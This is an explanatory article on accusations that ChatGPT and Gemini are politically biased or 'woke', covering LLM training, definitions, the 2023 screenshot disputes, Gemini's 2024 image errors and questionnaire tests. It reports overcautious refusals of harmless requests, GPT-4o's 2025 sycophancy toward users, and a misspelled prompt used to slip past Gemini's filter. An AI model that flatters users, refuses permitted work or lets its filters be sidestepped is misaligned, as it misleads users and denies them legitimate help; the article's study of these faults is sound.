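# Political Bias in ChatGPT and the Dispute over "Woke" AI

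## What ChatGPT is, and what "woke" and "bias" mean in this dispute

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that writes replies to the questions and requests users type. The American company OpenAI released it in late 2022. Within two months it had more than 100 million monthly users, according to *The politics of AI*, a 2023 commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings. In July 2026 OpenAI put the number of active users above a billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

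Since December 2022, conservative commentators have accused ChatGPT of favouring progressive views, and "woke" is their usual word for it. Researchers have tested the accusation on ChatGPT and its competitors with questionnaires, essay requests and pairs of matched questions. Companies have written rules on political neutrality, and the United States government now sets its own for the language models it buys. People on both sides often fail to address each other's arguments, partly because "bias" covers several faults, and partly because nobody can tell from an answer how the program produced it.

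### From training text to an answer

ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce the words likely to come next. OpenAI builds each model in two stages.

In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from books, websites and other sources. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the model's guesses are close to random. The training software repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct next word slightly more probable. After millions of sentences, the guesses are good. According to OpenAI, the weights then hold patterns learned from the text, not a stored copy of it. The company also removes some material before training, such as hate speech, adult content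 and spam, so human judgment affects even this stage.

A model that has only been pre-trained continues whatever text it is given. It may follow a question with four more questions instead of an answer, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training makes the model usable by shaping how it answers through ratings, examples and written rules. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps. The company first trains the model on good example answers, some written by people and some by existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model produces answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

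Some of those scores come from a reward model. People can't read every answer in a training run, so developers collect a limited number of judgments about which of two answers is better and train a second model to predict them. This reward model then scores the many answers that nobody has rated. If the raters preferred a certain tone on immigration, for example, the reward model can learn that preference and apply it to answers they never read. OpenAI also rewards agreement with its Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave.

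An episode from April 2025 shows how much the choice of training signals matters. OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers as a new signal in training GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture from the online textbook RLHF Book, the ratings passed through a reward model. Users tend to like agreement, and the new GPT-4o flattered them, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger. This fault is called sycophancy, a model's tendency to adapt its answers to what the user seems to believe or want. OpenAI concluded that the new signal, together with other changes, had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

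Late on a Sunday night, OpenAI made its first repair by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions, written in ordinary text, that the model receives before the user's message. The change required no training and removed much of the harm while engineers spent about another day restoring the older model. A system prompt may tell the model what tone to take, which topics to handle carefully or what today's date is. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* explains that when instructions conflict, OpenAI's platform-level rules come first, then those of the developer who built the application, then the user's.

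When someone sends a message, the software combines the system prompt, anything ChatGPT has saved about the user, the conversation so far and the new message into one text. The model produces the answer by continuing that text, one word or piece of a word at a time.

A fault in the answer can start at any of these points. The technical publisher O'Reilly suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a wrong answer about history probably comes from the pre-training data, while a condescending tone or a refusal of a reasonable request comes from post-training. A political lean is harder to trace, and researchers have had to run experiments to find its source.

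### Why the same question gets different answers

At each step the model gives every possible next word a probability, and the software then picks one at random, with likelier words picked more often. In an invented example, the word after "she turned" has a 70 per cent chance of being "right", 20 per cent of being "around" and 5 per cent of being "back". Each word depends on the earlier ones, so an unlikely pick early in an answer can change the rest of it.

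How much ChatGPT's answers vary depends on the question. When the think tank Brookings asked which month follows May, ChatGPT always answered June, but when asked for a poem about a famous person, it wrote a different one each time. Its answers to some political questions also varied. In April 2023 Brookings presented the statement that prosecutors should prosecute people arrested for low-level offences such as shoplifting, and allowed only "Support" or "Not support" as a reply. The version of ChatGPT that ran on the GPT-3.5 model answered "Support" every time, while the paid version, which ran on GPT-4, sometimes answered "Support" and sometimes "Not support".

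This makes a single screenshot weak evidence. Suppose a chatbot refuses one request in ten at random, regardless of whom the request is about. A thousand people each ask it for a poem about a Republican and a poem about a Democrat. About 90 of them will see it refuse only the Republican poem (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09), and about 90 will see it refuse only the Democrat poem. All 180 will have what looks like proof of bias, even though the chatbot refuses both requests equally often. Careful testers therefore ask the same thing many times. Brookings gave ChatGPT each statement in its published tables three times, which guards against the worst flukes but could still miss an answer that changes one time in ten.

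Besides varying by chance, ChatGPT's answers can change a lot with small differences in wording, and OpenAI keeps replacing the model. 9to5Mac listed a series of releases from GPT-5.1 in November 2025 to GPT-5.6 by July 2026, one of them partly meant to fix a tone that users found "cringe". A 2023 finding about "ChatGPT" applies to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and may not hold for the models people use today.

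ChatGPT also differs from the models inside it. Developers can reach the models through a programming interface (API), which lets their own software send text to a model and receive text back. The same model is often available through both ChatGPT and the API. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 for ChatGPT subscribers and for the API, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*. But through the API, the developer writes the system prompt or leaves it out, and the model has no saved information about the user unless the developer supplies it. ChatGPT adds OpenAI's own system prompt, its memory of the user and, for some questions, a web search. It may also switch models during a conversation. In October 2025 OpenAI described a router that passes messages showing signs of acute distress to a different kind of model.

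The interface suits researchers because a script can send it thousands of questions. The answers they collect are close, but not identical, to what a person reads in the app. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) has a similar gap. It covers written answers but leaves out behaviour tied to web search, on the ground that separate systems choose the sources.

### "Woke" and "DEI"

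"Woke" is African American English for "awake", and early in the twentieth century it came to mean alert to racial danger. In 1938 the folk singer Lead Belly followed his song about nine black youths falsely accused of rape in Scottsboro, Alabama, with a spoken warning that travellers there had "best stay woke". The word reached a much larger public after 2014, when a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, killed Michael Brown and Black Lives Matter activists took up "stay woke" as a slogan. By 2019 conservatives were using it mockingly.

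Merriam-Webster now lists two meanings of *woke*. The first is "aware of and actively attentive to important societal facts and issues", especially racial and social justice. The second is disapproving, and means liberal or progressive to a degree that the speaker finds unreasonable or extreme. Critics of ChatGPT use the word in the second sense. *What Does It Mean to Be ‘Woke’?* (2024), published by the conservative outlet The Daily Signal, defines it even more broadly as a "catchall term for the Left's ideology" and lists critical race theory as the first of four components.

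*What's woke?* (VanDreew, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) found a good deal of agreement among 1,126 Americans about which things are woke, but Republicans and Democrats differed in their reasons. Participants saw five pairs of lists and chose the more woke list in each pair. Each list combined twelve items, including a party, a politician, a profession, a company or product and a policy. Overall, Black Lives Matter, transgender people and Nancy Pelosi made a list seem more woke, while Donald Trump and book bans made it seem less so. Republicans judged lists more woke when they contained items associated with Democrats, and progressive content on race or gender had no clear effect of its own. Democrats showed the reverse pattern, responding to race and gender rather than party, mainly by judging lists with conservative items less woke. The exact figures may not hold nationally because this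 was a convenience sample, but the pattern fits a 2023 Ipsos poll cited in the paper. In that poll, 78 per cent of Democrats took "woke" to mean being informed about social injustice, while 56 per cent of Republicans took it to mean being overly politically correct and policing other people's words.

A Republican who calls ChatGPT woke may therefore mean that it sounds like a Democrat, but a Democrat may hear a complaint that it takes racism seriously. Because people understand the word so differently, no test can settle whether ChatGPT is woke.

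"Diversity, equity and inclusion", or DEI, causes similar trouble. It ordinarily means, roughly as Merriam-Webster's *diversity, equity and inclusion* defines it, the values and policies an organisation uses to treat people fairly and to include people from different groups, especially those it once excluded. In Alfonseca's *A look at what DEI means amid Trump executive orders* (2025), practitioners describe its purpose as correcting discriminatory practices. President Trump's January 2025 order, *Ending Radical and Wasteful Government DEI Programs and Preferencing* (Federal Register, 2025), calls the programmes themselves discrimination, and "illegal and immoral". Six months later, the Trump administration's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) extended the term to software. There, DEI includes distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how often different groups appear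 in a model's output, and incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

### Six things people call bias

"Bias" needs the same unpacking. In the list below, Brookings observed the examples that carry a date, and the others are invented.

- A lean on policy questions, that is, answers closer to one political side than to the other, averaged over many questions. In April 2023 ChatGPT supported the statement that banning the sale of semi-automatic weapons would benefit society, and did not support its opposite.
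- Unequal treatment of matched requests. In spring 2023 ChatGPT professed neutrality on whether Joe Biden and Donald Trump were good presidents, then listed "notable accomplishments" for Biden only.
- Selective refusal. In April 2023 ChatGPT wrote a poem about Biden and declined to write one about Trump (by early May it would write both).
- Loaded framing. A user asks about fences on the border, and the answer speaks throughout of "militarization", or throughout of "invasion".
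- A cultural default. A user asks for a description of a wedding, names no country, and gets a white dress and a church aisle.
- Worse treatment of a demographic group. A model gives the same CV a lower score when the name at the top suggests a black applicant.

A chatbot can have one of these faults without the others. A chatbot that refused every political question would show no selective refusal and no lean, but it would be useless to anyone writing an essay on abortion. A chatbot that agreed with Democrats on every policy could still score CVs fairly. A single opinionated answer does not establish a lean either. ChatGPT supported neither the statement that a universal basic income would be good policy nor the statement that it would be bad policy, so the first answer alone could have been mistaken for a conservative lean.

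The usual test for unequal treatment uses pairs of prompts that are identical except for the person, group or political side they name. A grader then has to compare the answers, and can mistake a polite non-answer for fairness. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, used as a grader, sometimes scored a pair as even-handed even though one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

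Definitions also differ in what they leave out. OpenAI counts five forms of political bias: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than the other, and refusing without good reason. This list omits cultural defaults and worse treatment of some demographic groups, so a model could score well on OpenAI's measure and still have serious problems with both.

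Correcting one bias can produce another. If an image generator's default is skewed towards white faces, its developer may train it to vary race and sex. But the same variation makes pictures of Vikings historically inaccurate. In his order on "woke AI", Trump objects to such pictures of Vikings, the Founding Fathers and the Pope.

### How an accurate answer can be slanted

Slant, meaning one-sidedness in a particular written answer as judged by readers, coders or another model, doesn't require a false statement. Take an imaginary city that has raised its minimum wage. A sound study finds that the lowest-paid workers now earn 9 per cent more a week, and that restaurants have cut one job in twenty because of the increase. Business groups opposed the measure and unions campaigned for it. Somebody asks a chatbot how the policy has worked out, and gets this:

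> The city's lowest-paid workers now earn 9 per cent more each week. That can decide whether a family on a tight budget pays the rent on time. Business groups had fought the increase for years.

Every sentence would pass a fact-check, but a reader would still conclude that the policy had succeeded and that only employers had objected. The passage leaves out the lost jobs, uses a family to illustrate the benefit, and mentions the opposition only once, in a way that makes it look self-interested. It would be just as easy to write an accurate passage that slants the other way, saying that restaurants have cut one job in twenty, that for a young person this can mean no first job, and that unions had pushed for the increase for years.

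OpenAI accepts the point and notes that bias can appear through framing, emphasis and selective evidence "even when individual facts are correct". Checking facts won't find this kind of bias, so somebody has to decide what a fair answer would have included. That is easy for the invented city, where there are only two findings and both belong in the answer. With abortion or immigration, people disagree about which facts matter, so an answer that one reader finds neutral will seem slanted to another.

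## How the charge that ChatGPT is "woke" arose and what its critics argue

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and people were complaining about its politics by the end of the year. In December Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later cut ties with it, tweeted that training AI "to be woke—in other words, lie" was a deadly danger, according to The Daily Beast's *Why ‘Woke’ Chatbots Are the New Culture War Battlefields*. The examples that made the charge famous came in January and February 2023.

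### The examples of early 2023

On 10 January, Tim Meads, an opinion writer at the conservative Daily Wire, posted two of his requests to ChatGPT. It had written him a story in which Biden beats Trump in a presidential debate. When he asked for one in which Trump wins, it replied that depicting a fictional victory of one candidate over the other was not appropriate.

Nate Hochman of the conservative magazine National Review saw the tweet and tried more pairs. He published the results that month in National Review's *ChatGPT Goes Woke*. Some of the refusals came with a heading, such as "False Election Narrative Prohibited". Hochman did not defend everything he had asked for, which included a story about why the water is turning frogs gay, a favourite theme of the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones. His complaint was that ChatGPT refused right-wing falsehoods and wrote left-wing ones. Other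 conservatives joined in, and Fox News and the Washington Examiner collected their findings. These are the best-known pairs:

| Who posted it (2023) | ChatGPT refused | ChatGPT wrote | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tim Meads, 10 January | A story in which Trump beats Biden in a debate | The same story with Biden winning | Fox News |
| Nate Hochman, January | A story in which Trump wins the 2020 election | A story in which Hillary Clinton beats Trump | National Review |
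| Nate Hochman, January | A story about Trump losing because of voter fraud | A story about the Democrat Stacey Abrams losing in Georgia because of voter suppression | National Review |
| Nate Hochman, January | A story about how Biden is corrupt | A story about how Trump is corrupt | National Review |
| Nate Hochman, January | Why drag queen story hour (drag performers reading to children) is bad for children | Why it is good for them | Fox News |
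| A Twitter user called Echo Chamber | A poem admiring Trump | A poem admiring Biden | Fox News |
| Senator Ted Cruz, 4 February | Something positive about Cruz | Something positive about Fidel Castro | Washington Examiner |
| Libs of TikTok, 7 February | Praise for the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro | Praise for the former CNN host Brian Stelter | Washington Examiner |

The poem spread most widely. One tweet about it, on 1 February, drew 29 million views, according to Semafor's *ChatGPT’s creators can’t figure out why it won’t talk about Trump*, and Musk replied that it was "a serious concern".

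Some of these pairs are much better matched than others. Trump in 2020 and Clinton in 2016 both lost, and in both cases the user wanted fiction. Cruz and Castro are a poor match, because a rule against praising serving politicians would produce the same result whatever the senator's party. (The poem for Biden suggests that ChatGPT followed no such rule.)

Alexander Zubatov, writing in the conservative journal American Greatness, objected to ChatGPT's policy leanings rather than to unequal treatment. He asked it directly for its positions instead of comparing its answers to paired prompts. ChatGPT said it was generally better to be for affirmative action than against it, and it also defended equity and Black Lives Matter. On illegal immigration, it said there were valid arguments on both sides.

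Aaron Sibarium, a journalist at the conservative Washington Free Beacon, then asked ChatGPT whether it would be morally acceptable to say a racial slur if that were the only way to stop a nuclear bomb from killing millions. ChatGPT said it was never acceptable, even hypothetically. According to AlterNet, Musk replied "Concerning" on 6 February. Vice's *Conservatives Are Obsessed With Getting ChatGPT to Say the N-Word* answered that no computer will ever be in a position to stop a nuclear war that way, while police facial recognition is already putting innocent black people in jail. Shapiro defended the criticism, saying that it is plainly bad morality to rank avoiding a slur above saving millions of lives. He was right on that narrow point, because Sibarium had asked for a moral judgment and ChatGPT gave one that very few people of any party would accept. The answer shows that ChatGPT applied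 a rule against offensive language where it made no sense, but a single question, without a matching one to compare it with, can't show that ChatGPT favours a party.

Later in February the activist Christopher Rufo, known for his campaigns against critical race theory, extended the charge from one company to federal policy. President Biden had issued an order calling for AI that "advances equity", which Rufo described as "a special mandate for woke AI". Flux's *Right-wing figures are reusing their bogus complaints about the media* (2023) replied that conservatives had made similar complaints about the news media for decades.

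OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged "shortcomings around bias" on 1 February. Two weeks later, in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), OpenAI accepted that many of the complaints were valid, but called any political bias a bug, not a feature. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told The Information "We made a mistake", meaning that OpenAI had been too slow to let users customise the chatbot.

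### How much a screenshot proves

A pair of screenshots can show that ChatGPT once granted one request and refused a matching one. The result counts as evidence of bias only if it recurs when other people try it, and some of the 2023 examples recurred much more reliably than others.

Hochman's results did not hold when another writer repeated his tests. On 22 January, in *Is ChatGPT Woke?*, the conservative-leaning legal blogger Patterico (2023) reported giving ChatGPT the two corruption requests in Hochman's exact words. It refused both, and it also refused to write either story about the losing candidate winning. Either writer's results may have been a fluke, or OpenAI may have changed the program in the days between the tests, which Patterico himself thought possible. Neither writer reported enough runs to tell which explanation is right.

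Four separate checks of the poem request got a refusal for Trump and a poem for Biden. Henry Brechter, managing editor of AllSides, a site that rates the political leanings of news outlets, ran one from a new account on 31 January. AllSides' *Biased AI?* notes that the fact-checkers at Snopes got the same result. So did Fox News Digital, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT 'woke bias'*, and Brookings in mid-April. If ChatGPT refused each poem at random with the same probability *p*, whoever it was about, the probability of a refusal for Trump and a poem for Biden would be *p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than one in four. All four checks would then come out that way at most once in 256 times. Unless many people got the opposite result and didn't report it, ChatGPT treated the two men differently.

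The poem may not have been typical. Arthur Holland Michel of the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs made this objection in Vice's *Conservatives Are Panicking About AI Bias, Think ChatGPT Has Gone ‘Woke’*. "Simply put, this is anecdotal," he said, since anyone can pick out the cases that confirm what they already believe. Take again an invented chatbot that refuses one request in ten at random. A user who tries 20 left-right pairs has an 85 per cent chance (1 − 0.91²⁰) of finding at least one in which it refuses only the conservative version. If he posts only that pair, his followers see what looks like a clear case of bias.

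A screenshot may also leave out earlier parts of the conversation. Patterico got two different answers from ChatGPT to the same question about Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader, by leading up to it in two different ways.

The evidence can also go out of date. By early May 2023 ChatGPT would write the Trump poem. This is good for users, and critics can fairly take it as a sign that they had found something, but nobody can now rerun the original test. A screenshot is most useful when it comes with the date, the model, the exact prompts, the number of runs and every pair tried, including the unremarkable ones, but hardly anyone provided these details in 2023.

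### Gemini's pictures, February 2024

A year later critics found another example in a Google product, and Google admitted the fault. The company had added image generation to Gemini, its rival to ChatGPT, early in February 2024. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) recounts that users of X began posting the results on Wednesday 21 February. Mike Wacker asked for the Founding Fathers and complained that asking for more historical accuracy produced less of it. Frank J. Fleming said he had a "new game" of trying to get Gemini to draw a Caucasian male, and that he had not yet won. Another user posted images of black, Asian and Indigenous soldiers in Nazi uniform. Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini’s ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity* reports that he had asked for a "1943 German Solidier", misspelling the prompt to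 get past Gemini's filter.

Musk called Gemini and OpenAI "woke" and "racist". House Republicans shared the New York Post's cover story with the caption "Joe Biden's America". On Thursday, Google turned off Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people.

Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* explained that Gemini rewrote a user's request before generating the picture, adding variety of race and sex. A request for a picture of a doctor might become a request for doctors of several races. One reason was that Gemini didn't know who was asking or what kind of person they expected to see, so offering a range raised the odds of pleasing them. The other was that image models trained on lopsided collections of pictures tend to produce white people by default and stereotypes of everyone else. OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 3, rewrote requests in the same way.

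On Friday Google senior vice-president Raghavan (2024) blamed two faults in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. First, Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to exclude cases "that should clearly not show a range", which accounts for the images of the Founding Fathers. Second, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests, which may account for some of Fleming's trouble. Raghavan said Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to create pictures of any group.

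By then people were also testing Gemini's written answers. In a screenshot that Musk shared, Gemini was asked whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm and replied that it was "difficult to say definitively". MPR News' *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results 'offended our users'* (2024) reports that a later test of the question produced an answer about the millions of deaths Stalin caused. Tim Carney of the Washington Examiner found that Gemini would argue for having no children but not for having many, and that it refused to give a recipe for foie gras on ethical grounds but described cannibalism as an issue with shades of grey. A column on these cases, The New York Times' *Should We Fear the Woke A.I* (2024), argued that "woke A.I." was a technical description rather than an insult. On 27 February Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told his staff that some of Gemini's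 responses had "shown bias" and were "completely unacceptable".

After Gemini drew black Vikings and a female Pope, critics dug up old tweets by Jack Krawczyk, who led the product at Google, and BGR's *Google Gemini Product Lead's Resurfaced Tweets May Explain The Chatbot's 'Forced Diversity'* treated them as a possible explanation. Albergotti (2024), in *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’*, blamed a technical failure in an attempt to reduce bias, and wrote that nobody at Google had set out to produce such images. That is surely true, but critics also objected to the policy that led to them. Google had chosen to vary the race of the people in its pictures, and Krawczyk said during the row that it would keep doing so for open-ended requests.

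### The complaint in 2025 and 2026

Since then, organisations have taken over from individual tweeters. The busiest is the Media Research Center (MRC), a conservative group that was monitoring the press for bias long before chatbots existed. In September 2025 its technology arm, MRC Free Speech America (2025), publicised a study in which the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, had five chatbots rate think tanks. Left-leaning think tanks averaged 4.4 for research quality and 3.8 for moral integrity, while right-leaning ones averaged 3 and 2.8. Averages over several chatbots are better evidence than a screenshot, but they show bias only if the two groups deserve equal marks, which the ratings can't establish.

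In October 2025 OpenAI reported that its newest model was less biased than earlier ones. MRC Free Speech America (2025) disputed this, citing several tests run since the model's release in August. It also complained that OpenAI had signed far more content deals with left-leaning news outlets than with right-leaning ones.

In its own tests, the group often puts one question to several chatbots. That same month it asked about people on the left who call Trump a fascist and an antisemite. MRC Free Speech America (2025) wanted the chatbots to say that the labels are absurd, and ChatGPT came closest. Claude, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, treated the question as open to interpretation, which the reviewer called "an egregious choice". The test measured agreement with the MRC's own view, so a reviewer who thought the question was open would have rated Claude highest.

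Its 2026 examples are mixed too. In January, Fox News reported, the MRC found that ChatGPT denied anyone named Charlie Kirk had ever been assassinated. Kirk, a conservative activist, was shot dead in September 2025. A model trained only on text from before then would get this wrong without a web search, whatever its political bias. Fox then asked three chatbots for the latest news on Graham Platner, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Maine whose crude old Reddit posts had resurfaced. Gemini listed four favourable developments before vaguely mentioning his "past online footprint", and Claude left out the newest revelations. ChatGPT reported that the posts were again central to the campaign, but not what was in them. Fox described no matching question about a Republican with an embarrassing past, so it is hard to know whether the answers reflect a bias towards Democrats or are just poor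 summaries of the news. Google told Fox that it designs Gemini not to favour any ideology or candidate.

The most substantial document of the year came from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. Fox covered it in April. "What we found was a general ideological bias", one of its authors, Matthew Burtell, told Macias (2026), in *The AI you use every day is biased*, and a reader could easily suppose that the institute had tested chatbots. It hadn't. The seven-page brief by Burtell and Mahmood (2026), in *AI Transparency*, dated 16 March, tested no models at all. It collects other people's results:

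- In a study that used eleven political questionnaires, 23 of 24 language models leaned left. The exception was a model that someone had deliberately trained to lean right.
- Right-leaning outlets made up less than 1 per cent of the news sources that AI systems cited.
- AI systems rated right-leaning news sources as less reliable than left-leaning ones, even where independent fact-checkers rated them about the same.
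- One AI system valued Nigerian lives about 20 times as highly as American lives.

The studies behind this list date from 2023 to 2025, so they cover older models than the ones people were using when the brief came out. The brief's "evidence that executives of AI companies deliberately bias their models" is an exchange from April 2025. The investor Paul Graham suggested biasing ChatGPT towards "better policies", and Altman thanked him for the "feature request" and said they would do it. The exchange can be read as a joke at least as easily as a serious plan.

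The brief is stronger on Gemini. It argues that people noticed Google's adjustments only because the pictures, such as those of black Founding Fathers, contradicted basic history. If a company made similar adjustments to answers about tax or abortion, they would be harder to notice because they wouldn't produce such obvious errors.

### The argument and the replies to it

Critics argue that ChatGPT treats left and right unequally and that the people who make it are responsible. Because an enormous number of people rely on ChatGPT, critics say a few companies may be shifting public opinion without the public's consent.

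There is better evidence of unequal treatment than the screenshots alone. Brookings, which is not a conservative institution, found plenty of contradictory answers in its 2023 tests but still concluded that many responses had a clear left-leaning bias.

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI deliberately made ChatGPT favor the left. In The College Fix's *ChatGPT refuses to write poem admiring Trump, produces poem praising Biden*, Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said that OpenAI had "deliberately retrained" a more neutral chatbot to follow left-wing ideology. Zubatov suspected that somebody had a "thumb on the scale". Semafor's sources inside OpenAI said that there was no rule or training about Trump, and that staff could not work out why ChatGPT refused to write the poem about him. Semafor guessed that the model may have learned to avoid Trump's name because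 the people who rated answers during training would have marked down abusive ones, and a great deal of online abuse concerns Trump.

If that guess is right, OpenAI's choices caused the refusal although nobody at OpenAI wanted it. Critics tend to treat cause and intention as the same thing, and defenders often answer only the charge that the bias was intended. Altman was franker than most of his defenders. He said in 2023 that the bias of the human raters worried him most, and that a company's employees could "one hundred percent" affect the bias of a system. In USA Today's *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023), Jake Denton of the conservative Heritage Foundation made a version of the charge that doesn't depend on a conspiracy. He agreed that no AI can be politically neutral and said that OpenAI had "overcorrected". OpenAI had reason to correct for offensive output, because Microsoft had released a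 chatbot called Tay on Twitter in 2016 and shut it down after it began to produce racial slurs.

Os Keyes, a researcher at the University of Washington, told Vice that building anything involves political choices about whose values it will represent, and that in this case the answer was apparently "not the far-right". Hochman, replying in National Review (2023), agreed that these systems can't be neutral about values, but argued that the public should openly debate which values are chosen. His example was ChatGPT's flat statement that transgender women are women, which he said settled a live dispute in favour of the minority view. In a Pew poll of May 2022, 60 per cent of Americans said that sex at birth determines whether someone is a man or a woman, up from 54 per cent in 2017.

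Hochman's progressive critics had told him that "reality has a liberal bias", or that ChatGPT wasn't left-wing and he was wrong. This is a good answer about the 2020 election, which Trump lost, but it doesn't settle a dispute that is partly about how to use a word. Hochman's own standard also has a weakness, because majorities change. A chatbot that followed the polls would have to revise its answers every few years and give Texans and Swedes different ones.

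The critics' premise that chatbots would reach a wide audience has held up better than their other premises. In February 2023, Semafor wrote that ChatGPT's political answers were about as consequential as a Magic 8 Ball's, since it got basic facts wrong and nobody treated it as a serious reference. Denton asked what would happen if chatbots replaced Google and Wikipedia. A Pew study that Fox cites found that 57 per cent of teenagers were using chatbots to search for information by 2025. ChatGPT now has more than a billion users.

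The critics of 2023 mostly assumed that ChatGPT changes people's political views. Burtell stated the reasoning explicitly, telling Fox that "AI is persuasive and it also leans left," so it may affect what people believe about policy. Testing this requires experiments, because a large audience and a political lean don't show that anyone's views have changed.

The most common reply to the critics concerns priorities. Vice pointed out that researchers had warned for years that AI systems discriminate against minorities, and that conservatives took an interest in bias only when they felt it themselves. Michel feared that the dispute over ChatGPT would distract from facial recognition, where errors put innocent people in jail. Hochman summarized this position as saying that the bias exists, it's good, and conservatives should stop complaining. His summary was unkind, but he had spotted a real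 gap in the reply, because the existence of a more serious bias doesn't show that the political one is imaginary. Not every conservative had ignored the earlier findings, either. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute told the Washington Examiner in February 2023 that AI had long reflected biases of race, gender and geography, and that developers had added data and restrictions to counter them.

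### What conservatives want done

Some critics want chatbots of their own. In February 2023 news emerged that Musk was planning one, which he called "based", conservative slang for the opposite of woke. Fortune (2023) reported the plan alongside a warning about political echo chambers. The researcher David Rozado had a similar worry and built RightWingGPT to illustrate it. According to Slashdot's *Researcher Builds RightWingGPT To Highlight Potential Bias In AI Systems*, the chatbot praised free markets, played down climate change and repeated right-wing misinformation, and Rozado never released it to the public.

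Musk's company xAI released a chatbot called Grok, and the right-wing network Gab built one called Arya, but neither has worked as planned. Both still leaned left in a June 2026 Washington Post test, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Grok has also erred in the other direction. *How to Prevent Woke AI* recounts that in May 2025 it began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects, which xAI blamed on unauthorised instructions in the system prompt. Evidently a chatbot's owner can't easily give it a consistent conservative outlook, though one person with access to the system prompt can temporarily distort its answers.

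Burtell and Mahmood ask Congress to make the largest developers publish the values they train for, how they test for bias and the results of those tests. Customers could then compare chatbots and leave the ones they disliked. They do not think the government should decide where a company sets "the ideological dial". Luis Cornelio of the MRC instead wants a wider range of training sources. He told WOAI's *Mainstream AI Models Being Called Out For Leftwing Bias* (2026) in September 2026 that developers rely too heavily on left-wing outlets.

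Republican officials have put pressure on AI companies. Roose reports in *The Chatbot Culture Wars Are Here* that House Republicans subpoenaed AI developers in March 2025 to find out whether they had colluded with the Biden administration to suppress conservative speech. In July, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, began investigating chatbots' answers about Trump, and Trump signed his order on "woke AI". Roose compares these actions to earlier Republican campaigns against social media companies, which also relied on legal threats and hand-picked examples and which he thinks often worked.

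Others on the right favored much milder responses. James Czerniawski of the libertarian group Americans for Prosperity said in 2023 that people should use ChatGPT alongside their own research, not in place of it. That July, the right-wing magazine The American Mind published *ChatGPT Isn't "Woke"*, an essay by a self-described "friendly critic" of conservatives. The writer took the complaints seriously and wanted them tested with more evidence and less emotion.

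## Testing chatbots with political questionnaires

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, researchers were testing its political leanings. Most of them gave it questionnaires written for people, such as the online quizzes that tell voters where they stand, and scored the answers as if a person had filled them in. Nearly all of these tests placed ChatGPT and its main competitors left of centre. The size of the lean varies considerably with the wording of the questions, and in a 2026 experiment its direction changed when the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican.

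### How a questionnaire test works

Researchers usually test chatbots with the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that dates from 2001. It has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website converts the answers into two scores between −10 and 10, one for economics (left to right) and one for social questions (libertarian to authoritarian).

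The researcher David Rozado, who built RightWingGPT, describes a typical procedure for giving such a quiz to a chatbot. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, did it in four steps:

1. A script sends the model one statement and the permitted answers. A line before the statement asks for the model's view, and a line after it tells the model to choose one of the answers. Rozado's script picked these lines at random from 18 openings and 28 endings, so that no single wording would determine the result.
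2. The script opens a new conversation for each statement, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.
3. A second model reads the reply and matches it to a permitted answer. If the first model has refused or made no clear choice, the script asks again, up to ten times.
4. The script scores the completed quiz, repeats the whole process ten times and averages the scores.

The Political Compass website does not publish its scoring formula. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed it by submitting 372 random sets of answers and working out the weights from the resulting scores. They found that 18 statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score and one affects neither. Switching from one extreme answer to the other on an economic statement moves the economic score by 1.1 points on average, so changing a few answers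 can make a model look noticeably more or less left-wing.

A score near zero is hard to interpret because it can come from moderate opinions, random answers, or strong left-wing views on some issues and strong right-wing views on others. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found the last pattern in several models with moderate averages.

### The first results

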